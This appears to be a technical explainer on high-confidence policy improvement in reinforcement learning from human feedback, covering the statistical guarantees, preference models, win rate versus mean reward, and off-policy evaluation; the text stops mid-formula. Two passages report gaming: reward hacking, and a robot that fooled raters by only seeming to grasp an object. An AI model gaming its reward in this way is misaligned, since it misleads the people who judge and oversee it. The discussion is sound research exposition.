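# High-confidence policy improvement from human feedback: bounding the risk that a newly learned policy is worse than its predecessor

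## What a guarantee of improvement says

High-confidence policy improvement from human feedback is a way of training a decision-making system on people's judgements while limiting, in advance, the chance that the new system is worse than the one it replaces. Whoever runs the training picks the limit, say 5%. The procedure then returns either a new system or nothing, in which case the old system stays in use. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score. The idea of setting such a limit comes from ordinary statistical testing.

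### Policies, rewards and preference labels

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and the rule may involve chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a map from situations to probability distributions over actions, and treats a rule that always picks the same action in a given situation as a special case. A robot controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands is a policy. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

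A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run of many steps, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy's performance, written $V(\pi)$ below, is its return averaged over the situations it will meet and its own random choices. Language-model training mostly treats a whole response as a single action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward and return are the same in that case.

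In a video game the reward can be the score, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a clumsy flip. They got a more elegant one from about 900 answers to the question "which of these two clips looks more like a backflip?", which took a person less than an hour. Each answer is a preference label, a rater's statement of which of two behaviours is better.

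To learn from labels one needs an assumption about how they relate to the score that people have in their heads, the ground-truth reward, which nobody observes. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with ground-truth rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}.$$

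If $y_1$ has a reward 1 higher than $y_2$, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so raters should pick $y_1$ about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged. This means we can estimate the gaps between rewards from labels, but not their absolute level, which we don't need to tell whether one policy beats another. The model also allows for rater mistakes, but only if they become rarer as the gap grows, in the way the formula specifies.

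### Training on preferences, and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these labels to train a policy. For language models, it starts with a model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Raters see pairs of its responses and mark the better one in each.

Engineers then fit a reward model, a function $\hat r$ that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They adjust it to make the collected labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which means minimising the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the formula assigns to each rater's choice. For a single label, this term is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower, so minimising the average pushes the reward model to agree with the raters.

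Last, an optimiser changes the policy so that its responses score well. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

that is, the average learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It is there because maximising the learned reward on its own makes responses worse, as Chittepu and colleagues recall from earlier experiments. In other settings the whole sequence runs in a loop. The backflip system went back to the rater again and again with the pairs of clips whose ranking it was least certain of.

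No step in this sequence estimates the probability that the new policy is worse than the old one. The raters supply a finite sample of noisy answers, and other prompts or raters would have produced a different fit, but the fitting step outputs a single function with no margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this function is fitted to predict comparisons, while the optimiser uses it as a score to guide learning, so a reward model that predicts comparisons well can still lead to a suboptimal policy. Optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, including those that score high by mistake. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) blame this reliance on a learned reward for RLHF's vulnerability to reward hacking, in which behaviour that nobody wanted gets high scores.

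Sometimes the labels are wrong. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, and raters approved even though it only appeared to be grasping the object. More such labels would presumably have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let raters judge depth.

The penalty for leaving the starting policy helps by discouraging large changes. If rewards are bounded, a policy very close to its starting point can't be much worse, but it can still be worse. Engineers tune the penalty's strength, $\beta$, and their choice doesn't come with a bound on the probability that the new policy is worse. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) go further and call the probability that conventional RLHF returns a poor policy "unacceptably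 high". That probability must depend on the task and the number of labels, and their own experiments are on simulated control problems, but conventional RLHF lacks the bound on any benchmark.

### The guarantee

Call the data $D$ and the procedure $a$, so that $a(D)$ is what comes out: either a policy or the message "no solution found". Let $\pi_b$ be the baseline policy, the predecessor now in use, and let $\delta$ be the failure probability that the user has chosen. The guarantee is

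$$\Pr\big(a(D) \text{ is a policy with } V(a(D)) < V(\pi_b)\big) \le \delta.$$

In *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Brunskill (2019) says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a procedure with this guarantee "will not change your policy to one that is worse than the current policy".

The only randomness in that line comes from $D$ and any random choices the procedure makes. The baseline, $\delta$, and the ground-truth reward behind $V$ are all fixed, though the reward is unknown. The probability is therefore over repeated draws of the data. If 1,000 teams each collected their own labels, in the same way and in the same number, and ran the same procedure with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at most 50 of them would replace their policy with a worse one.

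None of those teams learns from this how likely its own new policy is to be worse. Thomas (2015) gives an example of this confusion in the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower confidence bound on a new policy's performance, and the calculation gives 0.8. The researcher can report that 0.8 is a 95% lower confidence bound, meaning that it came from a method whose bounds exceed the true performance at most one time in twenty. It would be wrong to report that the policy's performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the performance and the bound are both fixed numbers, so the performance either is at least 0.8 or isn't. A degree of belief about this one policy would require a prior, which is a view of how good such policies tend to be before seeing the data, and the guarantee doesn't use one.

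Thomas also warns of a misreading that even people familiar with confidence intervals can make. If an algorithm satisfies the guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$ and returns a policy, the guarantee alone does not justify 95% confidence that this policy is no worse than the baseline. The algorithm might return a policy in only 10% of runs, and half of those policies might be worse than the baseline. The guarantee would still hold, because only 5% of all runs return a worse policy, but half of the policies put into use would be worse. In general, the share of bad policies among those returned can be as large as $\delta$ divided by the probability of returning a policy. At $\delta = 0.05$, that is 5% for an algorithm that always returns a policy and 10% for one that does so half the time. The dissertation gives an extreme example in which no policy can reach the required performance level, and the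 algorithm outputs "no solution found" with probability $1-\delta$ and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. This algorithm satisfies the definition even though every policy it returns falls short of that level.

The guarantee depends on counting "no solution found" as a safe outcome. This holds when the requirement is to be no worse than a predecessor, because the predecessor stays in place and is not worse than itself. When the requirement is an absolute limit, the safety of that outcome has to be assumed. Chittepu and colleagues make this assumption in HC-RLHF, a method that limits the harmfulness of responses without comparing the new policy to a predecessor. They let the practitioner decide whether to go back to a base model, which might also exceed the harm limit.

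The convention also allows a useless algorithm, one that ignores the data and always answers "no solution found", to satisfy the inequality for every $\delta$, including zero. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence that an algorithm is good until we know how often it returns a policy and how much better those policies are. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With 50 recorded runs, the strictest version of the algorithm never changed the policy in 100 repetitions of the experiment, so it never returned a worse policy but never improved on the old one either. With 900 recorded runs, the same version did find improvements.

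A later experiment by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), is a good model of reporting. The task was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, and the requirement was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial treatment. Over 200 trials the team plotted how often each method broke the requirement, and next to it how often each method changed the treatment at all, with the performance of the resulting treatments alongside. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised exactly that. The constrained algorithm never did, and it was finding safe improvements with one to five months of data. (Zero failures in 200 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%.)

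### From cautious steps to tested candidates

Research on policy updates that cannot make performance worse predates RLHF. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied the common method of estimating the value of each action and then switching, in every situation, to the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1% of the reward range, the permitted loss is 1.98 times that range, so the bound gives no protection.

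Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy that follows the estimates, and $\alpha$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Let $A$ be the average advantage of the actions that $\pi'$ picks, over the situations that the current policy visits, and let rewards run from 0 to $R$. Kakade and Langford proved that when $A$ is positive, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)A/4R$ raises performance by at least $A^2/8R$. Performance here is measured from a distribution of starting situations that the designer picks. The steps are small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, the new policy follows $\pi'$ instead of the current policy 0.025% of the time, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

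This method has proved hard to use as a practical safeguard. The theory specifies how much data each step needs only up to unstated constants, and Thomas found that on a toy grid world the algorithm needed more recorded runs for a single change of policy than his own methods needed to get close to the optimum. He adds that the comparison is unfair because the 2002 analysis was not meant to be used as a practical algorithm. The method is also hard to apply to modern systems because, according to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of it or its extensions yet keeps the guarantee at each step when a fitted function, such as a neural network, replaces an exact table of values.

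Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015 by placing no restrictions on the update. Any method may propose the new policy, and a statistical test on data reserved for that purpose then provides the protection. They called an algorithm safe if it returns a policy that performs below a user-chosen level with probability at most $\delta$, and they required this to hold for any setting of the algorithm's tuning parameters. The only assumption they allowed was that the environment follows fixed probabilistic rules, so that old data are a guide to the future.

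In his dissertation, later the same year, Thomas replaced the name "high confidence policy improvement" with "safe policy improvement" because he thought the first wrongly implied that improvement was guaranteed with high confidence. Conservative policy iteration gives that guarantee. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm will, with high probability, change it for the better. The 2015 algorithm guarantees only that a change for the worse is unlikely. Later work kept the new name. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) traces this work through Ghavamzadeh and colleagues in 2016 and Laroche and colleagues in 2019, who handled rarely seen situations by pessimism or by falling back on the baseline. The paper by Tse and colleagues uses the old name in its title, where it is best read as referring to the weaker guarantee.

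In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues generalised the definition. Let the user supply any function $g$ that measures undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and require

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Setting $g(\pi) = V(\pi_b) - V(\pi)$, and $g = 0$ for "no solution found", recovers the guarantee of no worse performance. Algorithms that meet such constraints are called Seldonian, which Thomas told UMass Amherst is a reference to Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. The constraint applies to the algorithm rather than to any single solution, so the designer has to show only once, before anyone uses the algorithm, that it meets the constraint. Users then don't have to tune penalties until the behaviour looks acceptable.

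In earlier reinforcement-learning work, the recorded data included the rewards, or at least whatever was needed to compute $g$. Preference data contain neither. In 2025, Tse and colleagues extended the guarantee to this case with the POSTPI algorithm, which takes a preference dataset, an initial policy and a confidence level, and bounds the probability of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the unobserved ground-truth reward. HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues, brought the Seldonian framework to language models in the same year, but it bounds the average output of a cost model that is itself fitted to preference labels. The $\delta$ in the guarantee does not cover that model's errors in predicting what people find harmful.

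## Choosing what "no worse" means

The guarantee covers only the comparison between the candidate's performance and the baseline's. Before collecting any labels, the team has to decide which quantity to compare, which policy serves as the baseline, how large a loss to tolerate, which prompts or tasks to include, and whose judgement counts. If the team makes these choices afterwards, the stated failure probability no longer holds. For example, if a policy falls short on five criteria and the team tests each at $\delta = 0.05$, the policy has up to a 25% chance of passing at least one test, and the team could report only that one.

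### The terms of the comparison

The natural baseline is the predecessor as people use it, with the same instructions and sampling settings, because beating a weakened copy is no evidence of how the new policy compares with the version in use.

The tolerated loss is a margin $\varepsilon \ge 0$ that relaxes the requirement to $V(\pi) \ge V(\pi_b) - \varepsilon$. Small margins require many labels, but the losses that larger margins allow can add up over successive updates. With a margin of 0.1, ten updates can each meet the requirement and still lower the policy's value by 1 in total.

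When collecting preference data, the experimenter specifies the distribution of prompts and the two sources of responses, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) describe in *Preference learning made easy*. The experimenter can influence the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other only by choosing where to collect the labels. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that the chosen labellers may be unrepresentative, or may make mistakes for lack of time, attention or care.

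### Mean reward and win rate can disagree

The guarantee so far has used expected reward. An obvious alternative is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the candidate wins, with the requirement

$$W(\pi,\pi_b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y_b)\big] \ge \tfrac12,$$

where $y$ comes from the candidate and $y_b$ from the baseline, on the same prompt.

These sound like two ways to ask for the same thing, but they aren't. Suppose the candidate's response scores 1 higher than the baseline's on 70% of prompts and 4 lower on the other 30%. Under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 73.1% of comparisons on the first kind of prompt and 1.8% on the second, so its win rate is

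$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517.$$

The candidate's mean reward changes by $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, so it fails on expected reward even though it passes on win rate.

This happens because a win probability can't fall below zero. A reward gap of $-4$ is four times as large as a gap of $+1$, but it moves the win probability only about twice as far from one half (48 percentage points against 23). In this example, mean reward falls once bad prompts make up more than 20% of the mix, while the win rate stays above one half until they reach about 32%. Between those two figures, the new policy is worse by mean reward but better by win rate. A team could therefore change the verdict just by sampling its test prompts differently.

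Mean reward and win rate can also disagree in the other direction. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. A policy that gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third has a mean reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third has a mean reward of 0.69, yet it wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against the first policy. Always giving the second response would maximise both mean reward and win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that, under Bradley–Terry, maximising either measure leads to the same policy. This result is little help here, because a test of "no worse" usually compares two policies that are both suboptimal.

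*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, for any win rate short of 100%, one group of responses can win at least that often against another and still have a lower mean reward, even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. This happens when the winning group includes a rare kind of response with an enormously low score. If the score gap between two competing responses can never exceed 4 in either direction, a candidate with lower mean reward can't win more than about 60% of comparisons. So a team that has only a win rate can sometimes still rule out a fall in mean reward, provided it has grounds for a cap on the score gap.

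### Which of the two to use

Zhang and Ranganath argue for win rate. They require an evaluation to increase with the preference probability when there is only one pair to compare, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that the only evaluations with both properties have the form $\mathbb{E}[h(p)]$, where $p$ is the preference probability and $h$ is any increasing function. Plain win rate uses $h(p) = p$. The difference in mean reward also has this form, with $h$ the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, but only if Bradley–Terry holds. Win rate doesn't need that assumption, and a team can estimate it by counting wins.

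Counting wins is appropriate when the claim is about which response people would pick. It's the wrong criterion when one bad outcome can outweigh many small gains. For example, nobody would accept a new insulin controller that does slightly better on most days but is dangerous on the rest. Expected reward is the right criterion in that case, if differences in reward reflect how much better or worse the outcomes are.

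With preference data that condition is hard to meet, because the scale comes from how consistently raters choose. A response with a harmless typo might lose 98% of comparisons against the same response without it, a gap of about 4 under Bradley–Terry. A serious error that few raters notice might lose only 55%, a gap of 0.2. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true gap by an attention factor that varies between comparisons. A true gap of 4 with an attention factor of 0.05 also gives 55%. In his analysis, labels alone can't separate the gap from the factor, so a near-tie may mean that the responses are equally good or that the raters missed the difference. Win rate can't distinguish these cases either, but a team that reports it doesn't claim to have measured the size of the difference.

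### A separate limit on harm

Some teams don't want harm traded against helpfulness at any rate of exchange. They then keep two scores and require the expected harm to stay below a limit $d$, as HC-RLHF does with its fixed limit, while reward does what it can:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

Here $C$ is a cost that rises with the harm in a response. This form is right when some level of harm would be unacceptable even if the predecessor already exceeded it. If the predecessor's level of harm is acceptable, a team can instead require that the candidate not exceed it.

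Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so they can't establish whether a cost is within an absolute limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore also ask raters whether each behaviour is safe, and treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary behaviour whose cost is exactly at the limit. They also found that a Bradley–Terry cost model tends to produce a symmetric distribution, whereas real costs often have a long tail, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to be in trouble again soon. Such a model can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the average cost, so that an unsafe policy appears to be within the limit.

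Their remedy is to train the model to put unsafe behaviour some distance above the limit instead of just over it. They prove that this makes the upper tail heavier, but the tail may still be too light or too heavy, depending on the distance the designer picks.

### Why a chain of wins need not be progress

Expected reward is a single number for each policy, so if B is no worse than A and C is no worse than B, then C is no worse than A. This doesn't always hold for win rates, as Munos and colleagues show with three policies that each pick one of three scores at random: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. If the higher score always wins, the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

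The circle survives if raters make Bradley–Terry mistakes, although the margins shrink to 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%. All three policies have a mean of 5, so one might say that nothing has been lost. But the margins leave room to lower the scores a little at each update:

| Policy | Equally likely scores | Mean | Win rate against the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 4, 9 | 5.00 | |
| Update 1 | 2.8, 4.8, 6.8 | 4.80 | 51.2% |
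| Update 2 | 0.6, 5.6, 7.6 | 4.60 | 51.2% |
| Update 3 | 1.58, 3.58, 8.58 | 4.58 | 50.1% |

Every update wins against its predecessor, but the last policy's scores are the first policy's scores with 0.42 subtracted from each, and it would win only 45.5% of comparisons against the first policy. Testing each update only against its predecessor would miss this decline. Also comparing every candidate with one fixed policy would reveal it, but would require more labels.

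In these examples the raters agree on what each response is worth, and the circle arises because policies are random. Circles can also arise among single responses when raters disagree. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank three responses consistently, but whose majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, by two to one each time. No reward function can reproduce these majority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can match the majority's order whenever the majority's preferences contain no such circle. It also proves that at least one circle is almost certain with three or more labellers and many responses, but this result assumes that rankings vary considerably at random, so it doesn't establish how common circles are on real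 prompts.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models, provide some evidence of cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy. However, one model still beats all the others, and a single cycle in a table of observed win rates could be due to sampling noise. Xing found more inconsistency around loops of models than sampling noise would explain. This rules out an exact Bradley–Terry score, but it doesn't show that any models beat one another in a cycle.

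Munos and colleagues, and later Ye and colleagues, instead look for a policy that no competing policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy, if found exactly, would pass a win-rate test against every baseline, including all its predecessors. Ye and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on how far a policy learned from recorded labels falls short of a version of this aim that also penalises distance from the starting model. But the bound depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses, and they doubt that coverage is good enough for real language models.

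### People who lose when the average gains

Suppose the 70% and the 30% in the earlier example are people instead of prompts, all judging the same pair of responses. The 70% gain 1 from the new response and the 30% lose 4, so the win rate is again 51.7% and the average change is again $-0.5$. A reward model can in principle learn from the prompt that the candidate is better on some prompts and much worse on others. But it usually has no information about who the rater is, so it fits one reward gap for everybody, and the gap that matches a 51.7% win rate is $+0.07$. With enough labels, a confidence bound on the learned reward would certify a small improvement even though people would be worse off on average.

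Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because if each person labels one pair, these data look exactly like those from a population in which everyone gains 0.07. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states more generally that a type of model can fit every individual without fitting the population. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) warns designers against treating utilities learned from preferences as expected utilities.

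Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the worst case. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1 and let each one answer a single comparison, following Bradley–Terry with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how reliably users pick what they prefer. Even with unlimited users, every learning method has some population on which the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's own by a factor of at least

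$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 5$ this is 2.5, so the method delivers at most about 40% of what was possible. The bound compares the method with the best policy, not with a predecessor, and the loss may be much smaller in real populations. But it means that a guarantee about average utility needs more than anonymous comparisons.

If a team knows which group each rater belongs to, it can require the candidate to be no worse for every group, usually by dividing the failure probability by the number of groups. With ten groups and $\delta = 0.05$, each group's bound may fail with probability at most 0.005, so the chance that any of the ten fails is at most 0.05. Under the usual normal approximation, a bound of the same width at this stricter level takes about 2.5 times as many labels. Each group also needs its own labels, so the total is about 25 times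 what one test of the whole population would take.

The team needs to divide $\delta$ among the groups if it wants to report a bound for each group, or to give the new policy only to the groups that passed. Dividing it is stricter than necessary for a single candidate that is chosen before the test and adopted only if every group passes. A candidate that is worse for some group must pass that group's test to be adopted, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ even if each test uses the full 0.05. Requiring every group to pass still means rejecting good candidates more often. If a real improvement passes each group's test with probability 0.9, and the tests are independent, it passes all ten only 35% of the time.

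### A constraint on every prompt

In the extreme case, each prompt is its own group and has its own constraint. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for harm, where a cost above 0 means that a response is unsafe. It is meant to prevent "safety compensation", in which an overcautious answer to a harmless question offsets a dangerous answer to another prompt. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of $-10$ and $+5$, the average is $-2.5$, which is below the limit even though half the answers are unsafe.

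Their method, RePO, penalises $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$, so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. In the two-prompt example this penalty is 2.5. During training the algorithm sorts each batch of responses by whether the cost exceeds 0. It optimises for helpfulness alone on the safe responses, and for both helpfulness and lower cost on the unsafe ones. The weight on cost never decreases during training and has a fixed cap.

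On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the comparison method SafeRLHF, which constrains the average cost, reached an average of $-6.92$, but only 76.74% of its outputs were safe, compared with 91.46% for RePO. Both methods were trained and scored with the same cost model, which makes them look safer. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, on a different mix of prompts, 45.91% were safe for SafeRLHF and 68.60% for RePO. RePO was still ahead with a different judge, but it is a training method and gives no bound on how often the resulting policy will be unsafe.

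*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead keeps safety as an average, arguing that enforcing it on every response would mean optimising against the worst case over all possible responses, which is brittle. Its penalty, $\max(\mathbb{E}[C],0)$, resembles RePO's but averages $C$ before taking the maximum, so it is zero in the two-prompt example.

No finite test can show that a policy is safe on every prompt, including untried ones, without strong assumptions about how prompts resemble each other. A team can instead bound the share of responses that are unsafe. This measure counts a very safe answer the same as a barely safe one, so extra safety in some answers cannot offset unsafe ones. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are unsafe, the team would need 299 independently sampled responses with no failures.

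## Splitting the data and testing a single candidate

Thomas and colleagues designed their 2015 procedure for tasks in which the recorded data include rewards. The data consist of runs. A run is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, stored with the probability that the policy in use gave to each action it took. The procedure rescales every run's return to lie between 0 and 1. The user supplies the failure probability $\delta$ and a required level of performance $v$, usually the baseline's. The procedure then has four steps:

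1. Put one fifth of the runs in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Search for one candidate policy, using only the training set. For every policy it considers, the search predicts the policy's performance and the lower confidence bound that the test set will give. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches $v$, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.
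3. Compute a $1-\delta$ lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. If the bound is at least $v$, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The one-fifth share is a rule of thumb, and Thomas lists finding a better one as an open problem. Training on more data helps the search but leaves less data for testing, which loosens the bound. The width of a confidence bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so testing on 80% of the data instead of all of it makes the bound about 12% wider.

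### Why the error is at most δ

Fix the training set, and with it the candidate $\pi_c$. The test runs are independent of the training runs, so as far as they are concerned $\pi_c$ is just a policy that somebody chose in advance. The lower confidence bound $L$ therefore satisfies

$$\Pr\big(L > V(\pi_c) \,\big|\, \text{training set}\big) \le \delta.$$

If $V(\pi_c) < v$, the procedure returns $\pi_c$ only when $L \ge v$, which means $L$ is larger than $V(\pi_c)$. This happens with probability at most $\delta$. If $V(\pi_c) \ge v$, returning $\pi_c$ is not an error. The probability of an error is therefore at most $\delta$ for every training set, and so also on average over training sets.

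The proof assumes nothing about how the search works, so a bad search makes an improvement less likely but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The proof does require the two sets to be independent. If the same customers appear in both, the search can fit those customers' habits, and the test will partly measure that fit. The proof also requires that the test be run only once. If a team adjusts a failed candidate and tries again on the same test data, it has carried out two tests, and the second candidate depends on the result of the first.

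The proof also assumes that $v$ is known. Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the baseline policy's performance in their experiments, so the guarantee is relative to that estimate. If the estimate is 0.02 too low, a candidate that is 0.02 worse than the baseline counts as good enough. To bound the risk of returning a candidate worse than the baseline itself, a team can compute an upper bound on the baseline's performance and a lower bound on the candidate's, each with failure probability $\delta/2$, and return the candidate only if its lower bound is at least the baseline's upper bound.

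### What goes wrong without the split

A simpler procedure would use all the data twice, first to find the policy with the highest lower bound and then to check whether that bound reaches $v$. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and got error rates that were much too high.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A test at $\delta = 0.05$ can pass a bad policy one time in twenty. With twenty bad policies and independent tests that each err 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them passes is

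$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The real figure may be lower, because tests on the same data aren't independent and twenty nearly identical policies would mostly pass or fail together. But a search covers far more than twenty policies. If 1,000 policies are all slightly worse than the baseline, and the errors in their estimates are independent, the best-looking one will appear about 3.2 standard errors better than it is, while passing a 5% test requires appearing only about 1.6 standard errors better than the baseline.

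Testing twenty candidates is legitimate if the team divides $\delta$ among them, as it would among groups of raters. A bound of the same width then takes about 2.9 times as many runs. Researchers who want to know which of twenty symptoms a drug relieves also need more data, because they have twenty questions to answer. Thomas points out that policy improvement requires only one new policy, so the team needs to test only one. He leaves open whether testing several candidates more strictly might sometimes work better. It might when the training set is too small to rank the candidates reliably.

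### Evaluating a new policy on old data

The test must estimate the candidate's average return from test runs that the baseline generated. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the runs. Suppose the baseline shows advertisement A to 80% of visitors and advertisement B to 20%, and the candidate would reverse these shares. Of 1,000 recorded visits, about 800 show A and 200 show B. If we count each A visit as $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ visits and each B visit as $0.8/0.2 = 4$, we get 200 and 800, which is the candidate's mix. Averaging the reweighted clicks estimates the candidate's click rate without running the candidate.

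For a run of $T$ steps the weight is a product of such ratios,

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$. Multiplying the run's return $R$ by $w$ gives a reweighted return $X = wR$, whose mean over the baseline's runs is $V(\pi_c)$. The environment's own probabilities, such as the chance that a visitor comes back, are the same under both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment. It does need the baseline to give some probability to every action that the candidate might take. Where the baseline doesn't, the average comes out too low, which is harmless for a lower bound.

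Because the ratios multiply, small differences between policies can produce huge weights over long runs. Suppose that in every situation the baseline takes the recommended action 90% of the time and the candidate takes it 99% of the time. The ratio for that action is 1.1, so a run that follows the recommendation at all 100 steps has a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. The candidate follows the recommendation throughout in 37% of its runs, but the baseline does so in only one run in about 38,000. A data set of 1,000 baseline runs has a 2.6% chance of containing such a run, and if it does, that run counts as much as 14,000 average ones. The estimate is therefore usually much too low and occasionally much too high.

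*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof by Guo, Thomas and Brunskill that the data these methods need grow exponentially with the length of the runs. The problem can occur in small tasks too. When Thomas used 500,000 runs of one grid-world policy to evaluate another, 357,160 of the reweighted returns fell into the lowest bin of his histogram.

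Two refinements reduce the spread. The first weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step when it arrived, because later actions can't have affected it. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) notes that this lowers the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased. The second divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the resulting estimate as biased but often much less variable, with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Thomas and colleagues use the biased estimate to compare policies during the search, where bias can't affect the guarantee, and the unbiased one for the test.

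### Three lower bounds

The test still has to turn $n$ reweighted returns $X_1, \dots, X_n$ into a lower bound on their mean. The textbook tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If every $X_i$ lies between 0 and $b$, then

$$\bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

is a $1-\delta$ lower confidence bound, where $\bar X$ is the sample average. For ordinary returns between 0 and 1, with 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the amount subtracted is 0.04. With weights of up to 14,000 it is more than 500, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 28 billion runs. Thomas recalls that his first experiments, which used an inequality of this kind, needed millions of runs to get a decent bound on a problem with two situations and two actions.

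Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived an inequality better suited to rare, very large values. It replaces each $X_i$ with $Y_i = \min(X_i, u)$, where $u$ is a cap. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the mean of the original ones. The bound is

$$\bar Y - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7u\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

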